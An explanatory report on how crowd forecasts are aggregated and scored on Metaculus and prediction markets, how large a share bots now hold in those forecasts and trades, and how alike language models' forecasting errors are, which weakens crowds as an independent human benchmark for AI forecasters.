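# Bots in forecasting crowds and the loss of an independent human benchmark

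## What is a crowd forecast, and why is AI measured against one?

A crowd forecast is a single probability for a future event that combines the judgments of many people. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus ask users for probabilities and take a median or mean, which is called an aggregate. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, and observers read the price as the crowd's probability.

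Researchers who build AI forecasters often grade them against crowd forecasts. The platforms and markets that produce these forecasts now also include bots, which are programs that use language models to submit forecasts or trades without a human deciding each one. A crowd forecast may therefore include some of the output of the systems it is used to measure.

### From many opinions to one number

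An example of a yes/no forecasting question is "Will US consumer prices rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025?" Whoever poses it has to name the source that settles it, in this case the official Consumer Price Index release. Once the figure is out, the question "resolves" Yes or No.

On Metaculus, each user enters a probability and can revise or withdraw it until the question closes. The site's aggregate, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In Metaculus's own worked example, Alex enters 80% and Bailey 60%, so the aggregate is 70%. Cedar then enters 20%, which lowers it to 60%. Because a median resists outliers, it would still be 60% if Cedar had entered 1%. When Bailey later withdraws, the aggregate falls to 50%. Both changes happen because someone joined or left the crowd, without anyone revising a forecast.

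*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes Kalshi's market on this inflation figure as it stood on May 7, 2025, six days before the release. A Yes contract, which would pay $1 if inflation came in above 0.3% and nothing otherwise, cost 32 cents. A No contract cost 72 cents. A trader who put the chance at 40% could expect to gain 8 cents on each Yes contract, before fees, and buying would use up the cheap offers and push the price up. A trader who put the chance at 20% had the same incentive to buy No, which would push the Yes price down. A Yes buyer and a No buyer together put up the $1 that one of them will collect (Kalshi, *How are prices determined*), so the 72-cent No offer was the other side of somebody's 28-cent bid for Yes.

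The probability a market displays depends on how the platform calculates it. Kalshi displayed 28%, the price of the last trade. Polymarket normally displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best asking price, which would have been 30% for the same orders.

A market price is also a less direct summary of a crowd's beliefs than a median of stated probabilities. Metaculus counts each forecaster once, apart from the adjustment for recency, while a market gives more influence to whoever stakes more money. Bürgi and colleagues review the theory of how prices relate to beliefs. In a simple model by the economist Charles Manski, risk-neutral traders put all their wealth into the contract they prefer, and a price of p is compatible with an average belief anywhere between p² and 2p − p². For a price of 30 cents, that range is 9% to 51%. In other models the price is close to the average belief,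 but these need particular assumptions about how much traders bet and how their beliefs are distributed.

In practice, the prices are still quite informative. Across 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, Bürgi and colleagues found that higher-priced contracts won more often and that prices became more accurate as markets neared their close. The clearest flaw was in contracts priced below 10 cents, whose buyers lost over 60% of their money.

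### Why averaging helps

If a perfect reading of the evidence supported a probability of 50%, Alex's forecast would be 30 points too high, Bailey's 10 points too high and Cedar's 30 points too low, for an average miss of about 23 points. Their mean forecast, 53.3%, would miss by only a little more than 3 points, because their errors point in different directions and largely cancel. The median, 60%, would miss by 10 points, still well under the average individual miss. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call this bracketing. If two people's estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth even once, averaging must do better than the average judge. Their experiments showed that people commonly fail to appreciate this.

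Now suppose all three have read the same analyst's note, which overstates the probability, and answer 80%, 80% and 70%. Their mean, 76.7%, misses by 26.7 points. This equals their average individual error, so averaging has not improved accuracy, and adding fifty more readers of the same note would not help either.

So the method needs errors that are only weakly related. Metaculus makes the same point when it explains the wisdom of the crowd, saying that individual biases balance out only if the whole group is not biased in the same way. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals*, Jack Soll says bracketing comes from people approaching a task differently, with different information and training. He adds that each new member of the crowd contributes less than the one before.

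Averaging also requires the individual forecasters to have some skill. Averaging a thousand random guesses between 0 and 100% produces something close to 50% on every question, which is useless. In a spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus combined the forecasts of its best bots into teams of increasing size and scored each team against a panel of paid human experts. The top bot alone scored −4.51, where zero would be parity with the experts. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, too close together for Metaculus to say which size was best. Beyond ten, the results worsened as weaker bots joined, then levelled off at around fifty bots.

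### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% on the inflation question scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the question resolves Yes and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it resolves No.

Suppose the question resolves Yes. Alex, Bailey and Cedar then score 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, an average of 0.28, while their mean forecast of 53.3% scores 0.218. If it resolves No, their average score is 0.347 and the mean forecast scores 0.284. The mean forecast beats the average member by 0.062 either way, because this gain depends only on how widely the three disagree. It does not beat every member, since Alex scores much better than the mean on a Yes. The median is not guaranteed to beat even the average member. On a No, the median forecast, Bailey's 60%, scores slightly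 worse than the three do on average.

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, and random guessing gets about 0.33. The Community Prediction scored 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021, according to Metaculus's general FAQ. In a separate analysis of 64 questions about AI, Metaculus found that the crowd did only 19% better than a constant 50%, which implies a score of about 0.21. This doesn't necessarily mean the forecasters had become worse, because scores also depend on the questions. Even a perfect forecaster can expect no better than 0.25 on an event with a true 50% chance, and a low score may only reflect easy questions.

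The peer score deals with this by comparing people on the same question. It uses the natural logarithm of the probability p that a forecaster gave to the outcome that actually happened. The formula in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* amounts to:

peer score = 100 × (ln p − the mean of ln p among the other forecasters)

If the inflation question resolves Yes, the three logarithms are −0.223 for Alex, −0.511 for Bailey and −1.609 for Cedar. Alex's peer score is 100 × (−0.223 + 1.060), or about +84. Bailey gets about +41 and Cedar about −124. The three scores add up to zero, as peer scores on a question always do. A hard question lowers everyone's logarithms, but peer scores depend only on the differences between forecasters.

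Zero on this scale is the average participant's score, not the aggregate's. The median of 60%, scored against our three forecasters, would earn about +27. A bot with a positive peer score has therefore beaten the average participant but may still have scored lower than the crowd. To compare the two directly, Metaculus computes a head-to-head score, which is the peer score the bot would get if the human aggregate were its only opponent. A bot at 70% against a crowd at 60% would score about +15 if the question resolves Yes and −29 if it resolves No.

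On ordinary questions, Metaculus averages scores over the time a forecast stands. In its bot tournaments, it mostly uses "spot" scores, which count only the forecast in place at one set time. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, meaning that forecasters get the best score, on average, by reporting the probability they believe.

### Why the crowd became the yardstick

Forecasts of numerical series can be compared with statistical models, but questions about wars, elections or company filings mostly lack such a benchmark. Researchers typically compare AI forecasts of events with human forecasters and prediction markets, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

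Developers compare AI with crowd forecasts partly because the crowd's answer is available before the outcome is known. A developer testing a new bot can wait months for questions to resolve or use questions that have already resolved, but the answers to those may have leaked into the model's training data or search results. With an open question, the developer can immediately check how close the bot comes to the crowd's current probability.

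This substitute is convenient but imperfect. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's synthesis of eleven of its own analyses, includes an experiment in which Metaculus staff tuned a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to bring the model's forecasts closer to the Community Prediction. The tuned prompt produced closer forecasts than the original, but it scored lower when both forecast live questions in autumn 2025, averaging 2.76 peer points per question compared with 4.71 for the original. Metaculus lists several possible reasons, including out-of-date Community Predictions, but has not tested them.

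Comparing a bot with the crowd also adjusts for difficulty, as the peer score does, because both have faced the same questions. A bot's score of 0.20 is more informative if we know that the crowd scored 0.21 on the same set. The margins can be very small. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot based on 177 past Metaculus questions, where the bot's Brier score was 0.0934 and the crowd's was 0.0952. The bot's figure included a statistical recalibration that the developers had not applied to the crowd. Without it the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Critics also suspected that later information had leaked into the bot's searches, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a failure to replicate the result on other questions.

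AI is measured against a crowd mainly because crowds are hard to beat. When Metaculus still scored tournament entrants against the Community Prediction, most of them scored below zero. Many found this demoralizing, and Metaculus gave that as a reason for moving to the peer score. But by May 2026 bots were nearing the Community Prediction's accuracy on Metaculus's continuing leaderboard, and Metaculus concluded that the Community Prediction was starting to offer the best bots little signal.

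### How a forecasting bot works

A typical bot has a base model, which is a general language model such as a GPT or Claude model, and a scaffold, which is the code that gathers news, prompts the model and combines its answers. In the simple bots that Metaculus runs itself, the scaffold sends the question to a news search service and pastes the summary it gets back into a prompt, along with the background, the exact resolution criteria and today's date. Following the prompt, the model writes down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, and then gives a probability. The scaffold repeats this several times (five, for the bots on Metaculus's leaderboard) and submits a combined forecast.

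Stronger bots build on the same design. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, runs several search and research tools in parallel and, by its maker's account, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question. In a survey after the autumn 2025 tournament, 86% of the winners combined several forecasts, and winners averaged about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the rest. The five best bots in that tournament beat a plain bot with the same base model by 5 to 11 peer points per question, so the scaffold matters. But the choice of base model mattered most in the first four tournaments, and 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered the autumn survey had picked one of the few frontier models.

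### What "independent" means for a benchmark

"Independent" has two meanings here. Forecasters' errors are independent when knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict another's, and averaging forecasts works because of this independence. A human benchmark is the human forecast or aggregate against which an AI forecaster is scored. It is independent of that forecaster when it doesn't include forecasts from the forecaster itself or its close relatives. The most obvious close relative is another bot on the same base model. A bot on a sibling model from the same developer may also count, depending on how similar the two bots' mistakes are.

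Bots can also copy the crowd. When Metaculus began its bot tournaments in 2024, it pointed out that a bot that simply repeated the Community Prediction would do extremely well without any ability to reason. It therefore kept humans and bots from seeing each other's forecasts while questions were open. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a similar precaution for human entrants, in which many tournament questions begin with a period when nobody can see the Community Prediction.

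Metaculus excludes bot forecasts from its aggregates by default, though a user can include them. It still counts a forecast as human if a person copied it from a chatbot. Market prices have no comparable filter because they reflect all orders, including those from bots.

If two bots with the same base model join Alex, Bailey and Cedar and both forecast 75%, the median of the five forecasts is 75%. If the question resolves Yes, the aggregate's Brier score improves from 0.16 to about 0.06, which is good for anyone who only wants an accurate forecast. But either bot's head-to-head score against that aggregate is exactly zero, whether the question resolves Yes or No, because the aggregate is the same as the bot's own forecast.

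## How large a share of forecasts and trades comes from bots?

When two bots joined Alex, Bailey and Cedar, they made up 40% of the crowd, which was enough to put the median exactly on their own forecast. Whether bots come close to 40% of a real crowd depends on whether one measures their share of a platform's accounts, of its forecasts or trades, of the weight in its published aggregate or, on a market, of the volume.

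Bots' shares of accounts, trades and volume can differ greatly within one crowd. Polymarket runs markets on whether the price of Bitcoin or another cryptocurrency will rise or fall over the next five minutes. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026), an analysis of a month of this trading for the blockchain data company Dune, found 6,189 automated addresses and 43,898 casual ones. An address is roughly an account, and "automated" covers any trading program, with or without a language model. Automated addresses made up 12% of the two groups combined and made 99.7% of their trades (56 million, compared with 166,000 by casual addresses). But they accounted for only 55% of all volume in these markets, because they place very small bets and because the total includes traders who fall between the two groups.

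### Bot accounts

The best counts of bot accounts come from Metaculus, which has run bot-only tournaments since July 2024. In the first one, bot makers could start their programs by hand each day, but no person could submit individual forecasts. The tournaments had 44 bots in the last quarter of 2024, 45 in the first quarter of 2025, 96 in the second and, by Metaculus's count, 173 in spring 2026.

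Metaculus itself accounts for about two-fifths of this growth. It entered 11 of the 45 bots in early 2025, according to its *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, and 62 of the 173 in spring 2026. Entries from others rose about threefold, from 34 to 111. There are also fewer separate makers than bots. For example, two of the top five bots in spring 2026, Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, share the name of the forecasting startup Preseen.

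Entering is also cheap. Metaculus tells prospective bot makers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cover the cost of model calls for entrants in the seasonal tournament. There is also $175,000 a year in prizes. The number of entrants therefore mostly reflects interest in a subsidised contest, and we can't use it to estimate how many bots use the rest of the site.

The human aggregate does not include forecasts from the bots in these tournaments. In the first season, people answered some of the same questions in a different part of the site, according to Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*. Metaculus later began importing most of the tournament questions from its regular feed so that it could compare the bots with the Community Prediction.

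Bots compete alongside people in other contests. The best known is the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about four months. Metaculus (2026) calls it the site's most popular human tournament and lets bots enter, though they can't win prizes. (They can in a smaller series called Market Pulse.)

The simple bots that Metaculus runs itself ranked high in three successive Cups. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives their best places as 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 in autumn 2025 and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. These ranks overstate the bots' skill, because the Cup rewards answering many questions and most entrants answer few. Among entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, the same bots came 37th of 51, 23rd of 42 and 33rd of 54.

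Bots from outside did much better. Preseen's bot came third in the spring 2026 Cup, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen. In August, during the summer Cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places. They finished first, second and fifth when it ended on September 5, with fifth place going to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Results for the next season, which began in September, are due around the end of the year.

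None of this shows what share of the Cup's accounts were bots. Bots took three of the top five places in a field of "hundreds of entrants", but the Hindustan Times doesn't say how many of those entrants were bots. A few very good bots could produce the same result as many bots of mixed quality. The rankings in the annual contest that the blog Astral Codex Ten runs with Metaculus don't show the bots' share either. The blog's *Open Thread 419* (2026) puts the two best bots in the 2025 contest 9th and 11th among 2,975 participants, but describes the field only as "mostly human".

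### Bot forecasts

A bot typically submits far more forecasts than a person does. In the spring 2026 Cup, only about 5% of entrants answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Bots normally answer nearly every question; GreeneiBot2, for example, forecast on 288 of the 297 in that season's bot tournament. Bots will therefore usually have a larger share of a platform's forecasts than of its accounts.

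Metaculus has published no site-wide split between human and bot forecasts, so the bots' share is hard to determine, but its spring 2026 results allow a partial estimate. Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots on 327 questions, and they answered an average of 307 each, for a total of about 20,000 forecasts. Its panel of ten paid experts made 984 forecasts on the 99 questions it shared with the bots. On a typical shared question, Metaculus's own bots outnumbered the panel by about six to one, not counting the 111 bots from outside.

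This ratio leaves out ordinary users, who may also have answered many of these questions on the main site. It also depends on what counts as a forecast. The seasonal bot tournament doesn't require bots to update, so they can submit once per question. Bots in Market Pulse are asked to revise their forecasts continuously, and one that revises daily for two months could be counted as making one forecast or 60.

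Bots are also making more forecasts outside the seasonal tournament. Metaculus runs a second contest, MiniBench, in back-to-back two-week rounds of about 60 automatically generated questions. Together, three seasonal tournaments of 300 to 500 questions each and 26 MiniBench rounds give bots about 2,500 to 3,000 questions a year. Metaculus also runs major AI models on most of the site's open questions to rank the models as those questions resolve, according to its *FutureEval* (2026).

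That last practice matters more for the human benchmark than the size of any tournament. In 2024 humans and bots forecast in separate places. Now bots also forecast on the ordinary questions, and in the Cup people and bots compete on the same questions. Only the rule about which forecasts count keeps the Community Prediction human.

### Weight in the published aggregate

Metaculus leaves bots out of its aggregates by default, according to the copy of its FAQ dated October 27, 2025. When an aggregate includes them, the sidebar shows "Include Bots". On a question with the default setting, bots therefore have zero weight in the aggregate, however many of them have forecast.

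Metaculus has considered reversing this default. In September 2025, code contributor lsabor (2025) proposed a change to resolve an issue titled "created questions should default to include bots in aggregates = True". A colleague approved the code but asked that nobody merge it until the product team agreed. On September 17, lsabor moved the discussion to Slack, out of public view. It is unclear whether Metaculus adopted the change.

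Some later statements suggest that Metaculus still treats its crowd as human. Under the rules of its spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus compares bots with the "human community prediction". In a February 2026 announcement, Metaculus (2026) called its community's predictions one of its "human baselines". But the default on new questions remains unclear, because Metaculus could show visitors an aggregate that includes bots and still score bots against a human-only one. Researchers who take a Community Prediction from a question created since autumn 2025 should check the sidebar for the label before calling it a human forecast.

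The setting could make a large difference. If all 65 of Metaculus's ranked bots and the 54 most active entrants in the spring 2026 Cup forecast on the same question, and the aggregate counted everyone equally, the bots would have 55% of the weight when included and none when excluded. Once bots hold more than half the weight, the median can't fall outside the range of their forecasts, whatever people predict. In practice, occasional human forecasters would dilute the bots' weight. But the extra weight on recent forecasts favours whoever updates most often, and a program can update with very little effort.

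Metaculus has not published the bots' actual weight on questions that include them. That weight would vary by question, and calculating it would require the individual forecasts and their times.

Markets have no such setting, but their rules can still influence what bots do. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, an account that described itself as a bot proposed in 2024 that bots should only post offers on sports questions, not accept other traders' offers. It argued that accepting them added no value and spoiled the fun for humans. At one point, Manifold's traders gave the proposal a 9% chance of adoption by the end of the year. Bots could therefore trade freely on Manifold in 2024, though the rules may have changed since.

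Polymarket supports outside software. According to Armani, its Builder Program has 231 registered integrations, including trading bots and tools that let people trade from the messaging apps Telegram and Discord. Polymarket also returns 20–25% of its net fee revenue to traders who post standing offers, many of whom probably use software.

### Trading volume

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can study how each address behaves. Armani classified the addresses that traded in "Up or Down" crypto markets between February 15 and March 15, 2026, by their trading patterns, and counted two groups as automated. Heavy bots made at least 10,000 trades, spread over at least 20 days and at least 20 different hours of the day. Active bots made at least 1,000 trades, spread over at least 10 days.

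Shorter markets were generally more automated. Automated addresses accounted for 55% of the volume in five-minute markets and 62% in fifteen-minute markets, which had existed for longer. Their share fell to 45% in hourly markets and 31% in contracts lasting from four hours to a week. Casual and regular traders together accounted for 4–5% of the volume in five- and fifteen-minute markets, but 41% in the longest contracts.

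Classifying addresses by how often they trade produces errors in both directions. Armani acknowledges that a person who taps a button in a Telegram tool hundreds of times a day can look exactly like a program. Addresses that made more than 100 trades but missed the bot thresholds accounted for another 40% of the volume in five-minute markets, and Armani thinks some of them were partly automated. If all of them were, the automated share would be about 95%.

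These figures also cover only one side of each trade. In a trade, one trader, the taker, accepts an offer that another, the maker, has already posted. Armani classified the takers and measured volume only on their side to avoid counting it twice. The figures therefore include arbitrage programs that accept mispriced offers. They include market-making programs, which continuously post offers to buy and sell, only when those programs accept someone else's offer. This gap is important for anyone who uses the price as a benchmark, because the midpoint that Polymarket displays comes from the makers' standing offers.

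Armani measures volume by counting contracts, each with a face value of $1, so $10 spent on contracts at 50 cents counts as $20 of volume, while $10 spent at 5 cents counts as $200. Automated addresses could therefore account for 55% of this volume but a quite different share of the money spent.

Armani's method doesn't detect whether a bot uses a language model. Armani's 6,189 automated addresses in five-minute markets made about 9,000 trades each in the month, or roughly 300 a day, and automated trades in the fast markets averaged $6–7. Bloomberg, which Armani quotes, describes software that exploits tiny price differences within milliseconds, which is very different from a bot that searches the news and reasons about a question. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the most successful bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament cost about $1.40 per question to run, a fifth or more of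 the average stake on one of these trades. A bot could use a cheaper model that does less work, and could base many trades on one forecast, but most of this activity is probably conventional automated trading.

The method would also miss many bots that do use language models. A bot that studied a few political questions a day and bet on each would make perhaps 100 trades in a month, far short of the 1,000 needed to count as automated. Armani's figures therefore aren't even a rough estimate of how much trading language models do, because they include a great deal of other software and leave out the kind of bot that most resembles an AI forecaster.

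### From fast crypto markets to whole platforms

The 55–62% figure does not apply to Polymarket as a whole. Armani puts fast crypto markets at roughly 20–25% of the platform's volume in early 2026. If automated takers accounted for 55–62% of that, their trades in these markets would make up 11–16% of all Polymarket volume. The true share would be slightly smaller because the hourly markets are less automated. Any automated trading in politics, sports and other markets would add to this share, but Armani did not measure it.

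Subjects other than crypto make up most of the volume. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) finds that since July 2024 crypto has made up 20% of volume on Polymarket and 7% on Kalshi, compared with 39% and 80% for sports and 32% and 4% for politics. Researchers mostly test AI forecasters on questions about politics, economics and technology, and very few of these resemble a five-minute bet on Bitcoin. Armani's study therefore provides no bot share for the markets that matter most as benchmarks.

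Kalshi is an even larger gap in the data. It had more than half of the two platforms' combined volume of about $24 billion in April 2026, while Polymarket's international site had $9 billion and its US site $1.3 billion. Kalshi's main order book is not on a public blockchain, so outsiders can't classify its accounts the way Armani classified Polymarket's addresses. Kalshi could do so, as could its regulator if it had the account records.

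### The 30% claims

One claim is that AI agents produce 30% or more of the volume in prediction markets, and another is that they run 30% of Polymarket's wallets (here, addresses). Armani's data support neither claim, and both warrant caution unless they come with a clear account of who measured what.

To reach 30% of Polymarket's volume, automated takers of every kind would need about a fifth to a quarter of the volume outside the fast crypto markets, on top of their share within them. That isn't implausible, given that they have 31% in the slower crypto contracts. But the 30% would include arbitrage scripts, which don't need a language model, so it wouldn't be a figure for AI agents alone.

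The claim about wallets has less support. Even in five-minute markets, automated addresses were at most 12% of the addresses that took offers, since adding the traders in the middle to the total would only lower the percentage. For bots to make up 30% of wallets across the platform, there would have to be many that trade too rarely to meet Armani's thresholds. Such bots may exist, but identifying them would require other evidence, such as the software they use to connect. Even a correct count of wallets would be a poor measure of influence on prices, because one operator can open many wallets and most of them may hold very little money.

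The 31% for slower crypto contracts is the closest measured number to the one in these claims. It is the share of taker volume that came from trading programs of all kinds, in one category of market over one month, so it doesn't show that AI agents make about 30% of trades on Polymarket.

### Is the share growing?

Metaculus's records show that the number of bots entering its tournaments grew from 45 to 173 in about a year. The Cup results show that the best bots have also become much better, which gives people a reason to enter more. There is no comparable series for the bots' share of all forecasts on the site. In October 2025, bots had zero weight in the Community Prediction by default, and their weight can have grown since then only on questions where someone has included them.

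Armani's single month of classified addresses can't show a trend in the automated share of market trading, but the mix of trading offers some indirect evidence. Fast crypto markets grew from less than 10% of Polymarket's volume in their first weeks, in September 2025, to 20–25% by early 2026. If these markets are more automated than the rest of the platform, their growth alone would have raised the platform's automated share. For example, with steady automation rates of 60% in the fast markets and 30% elsewhere, a rise from 10% to 20% of volume would have added 3 percentage points. The 30% is an assumption, because Armani did not measure automation outside these crypto markets. Growth in fast trading programs also doesn't imply that language models have gained a larger role in pricing elections.

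Pew Research Center finds that combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from less than $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. This growth doesn't show what share of trades comes from bots either, because it could have come from new human customers betting on sports or from software.

Much of the expectation that AI will take over the markets comes from people who sell AI forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, as predicting in October 2026 that AI forecasting systems will soon dominate sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of its competitor Mantic, was more cautious about financial markets generally. He thought AI forecasting was "probably already having a small impact", because some of his customers use it in their trading decisions.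 If those customers place the orders themselves, even a perfectly accurate count of bot trades would leave theirs out.

Veselovsky may turn out to be right, and his company's results give him some grounds for confidence. So far, though, only the growth in the number of bots in Metaculus's tournaments is documented. Their share of Metaculus's forecasts, or of trading on the markets, is still only presumed to be growing. A researcher can be fairly sure that a Community Prediction from early 2025 contains no declared bots, but has no reliable figure for how much of the trading behind a Polymarket election price came from language models.

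## How alike are language models' errors, and do human forecasters adopt them?

The effect of having a given proportion of bots in a crowd depends on how similar their mistakes are, because averaging can't cancel errors that many bots share. People can also pick up a model's mistakes by consulting a chatbot before they forecast, so a crowd with no bot accounts may still contain those mistakes.

Spiro (2026) reports three studies of Metaculus questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. In the first, Spiro compared the errors of three language models. In the other two, Spiro looked for signs that the Metaculus crowd had come to resemble the models after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

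### Three models on 568 questions

Spiro collected 568 yes/no questions that resolved between January 2019 and December 2025 and had at least 20 human forecasters each. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the title and background of every question and asked each model for only a probability. The models had no news search or other scaffolding that a tournament bot would have.

Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. A forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the question resolves Yes and +0.7 if it resolves No. The correlation between two models' errors measures how closely they rise and fall together across the questions. It was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concluded that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

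All three models also overestimated the chance of a Yes, GPT-4o by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. This shared bias doesn't contribute to the 0.77 correlation, because constant differences don't affect a correlation, but the models' mean forecast would still be about 11 points too high.

Because Spiro ran the models in 2025, they may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right with more than 95% confidence. Without these questions the mean correlation was 0.78, so leaked answers probably don't explain the correlation. But the models' Brier scores on the remaining 414 questions were poor: 0.21 for Claude, 0.24 for GPT-4o and 0.25 for Gemini. Forecasting 50% on every question would score about the same. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.10.

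### How much comes from the shared outcome

Spiro's measure subtracts the same outcome from both models' forecasts, which alone makes their errors move together. This problem matters most for weak forecasters. Two people who answer 50% to every question express no opinion, yet their errors have a correlation of 1, because both have an error of −0.5 on every Yes and +0.5 on every No.

Random guessing also produces highly correlated errors. Suppose two people each pick a number between 0 and 100% at random, and half the questions resolve Yes. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and the variance of each person's guesses is about 0.083, so each person's errors have a variance of 0.333. Both people's errors share the 0.25 from the outcomes, so their correlation is 0.25 ÷ 0.333, or 0.75, which is almost as high as Spiro's average for the three models.

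For forecasters with some skill, we can estimate how much correlation to expect from the outcome alone. Suppose two equally accurate forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they put at 70% happen 70% of the time, and their forecasts have nothing in common beyond their link to the outcome. If y is the fraction of questions that resolve Yes, then:

expected error correlation = Brier score ÷ (y × (1 − y))

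The three models had an average Brier score of 0.175 on the full set. If half the questions resolved Yes, the expected correlation would be 0.70. If 30% did, which is roughly the rate on Metaculus's main feed, it would be 0.83. Spiro doesn't report the rate for this sample. The models were also poorly calibrated, which would usually lower the expected correlation, so some of the 0.77 may well reflect shared judgement. But a large part of it could come from the outcomes, and Spiro's published figures aren't enough to separate the two.

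One remedy would be to calculate the correlation separately for questions that resolved Yes and questions that resolved No. The outcome is constant within each group, so random guessers' errors would be uncorrelated. Another remedy would be to correlate each model's errors with those of the Community Prediction on the same questions. Spiro had the data for both calculations but reports neither.

Spiro states that error correlations within human crowds are typically 0.1 to 0.3, which would make the models three to five times as correlated as people, and cites a 2014 article by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick. Spiro doesn't explain what the people in it were forecasting or how their errors were measured, and the range is very unlikely to be comparable with the models' figures. By the formula above, if half the questions resolved Yes, the outcome alone would push two people's correlation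 above 0.3 unless their Brier scores were below 0.075. The whole Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on Spiro's questions, and most of its members would have done worse, so the correlation between individual human forecasters would probably be far above 0.3 on Spiro's measure too. The "three to five times" claim isn't reliable until someone measures people and models on the same questions.

The same problem affects Spiro's estimate that the three models are worth only about 1.3 independent forecasters. (The usual formula gives 1.2 for a correlation of 0.77.)

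### Measures that avoid the problem

Models' forecasts can be compared with each other without using the outcomes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at Mantic, a forecasting startup, took this approach in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. They gathered research in advance for each of 113 yes/no questions from Metaculus's spring 2025 bot tournament. Then they collected forecasts from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Mantic had fine-tuned on other forecasting questions.

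Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, calculates how far two forecasts are from their midpoint in terms of information. It is zero for identical forecasts and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, for forecasts of 0% and 100%. For 60% and 80% it is 0.024. Forecasts of 2% and 22% are also 20 points apart, but their divergence is 0.054 because moving from 2% to 22% changes the odds much more.

Averaged over the questions, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were close to Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4 and the fine-tuned model were further away. To see whether this mattered, Aitchison and colleagues tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models, with no more than three from any one. The best combination had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi. They then excluded each model in turn and looked for the best combination without it.

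Removing Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing the fine-tuned model lowered it by 0.6, and removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, since the rest of the team made similar forecasts. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but the five models' individual scores were within a few points of each other, so a new member could improve the team mainly by making different forecasts, as Grok did.

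These figures are rough because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they had no confidence intervals. They consider the ranking more reliable than the sizes of the gaps. Their measure also can't show whether two models agree because both are right or because both made the same mistake.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used squared errors. Unlike raw errors, these don't make two random guessers look alike, because they record the size of a miss but not its direction. Douven asked 15 models, without search, about questions from Manifold, and analysed 94 that resolved after every model's training data ended. He then fitted a simple statistical model to decide how much weight to give each of the 15. The weights tended to be larger for models with unusual errors (a rank correlation of 0.48) and had almost no relationship with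 individual accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, the 0.48 correlation falls just short of conventional statistical significance, but it fits Mantic's finding about Grok.

On multiple-choice tests, researchers can measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. (This doesn't work for yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer.) *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more often on wrong answers if they share a developer or a base architecture, and also if they are individually more accurate. If forecasting follows the same pattern, bots' errors could become more alike as their makers switch to better models, even if they choose models from different companies.

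Models from different companies are still not interchangeable. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro review each other's forecasts on 202 tournament questions and then revise their own. When all three had the same information, this reduced their logarithmic error by about 4%. Three copies of a single model gained nothing from the same exercise. As Xu and colleagues point out, the experiment didn't measure whether the three models' errors were more distinct, so it remains a guess that this explains the gain.

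### Why models and bots resemble each other

Spiro suggests, but does not test, three reasons why models are alike. Developers train their models on large parts of the same public internet, so the models learn from the same news stories and commentary. The developers then fine-tune them in similar ways, especially through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters prefer. The major models also share a basic design, the transformer.

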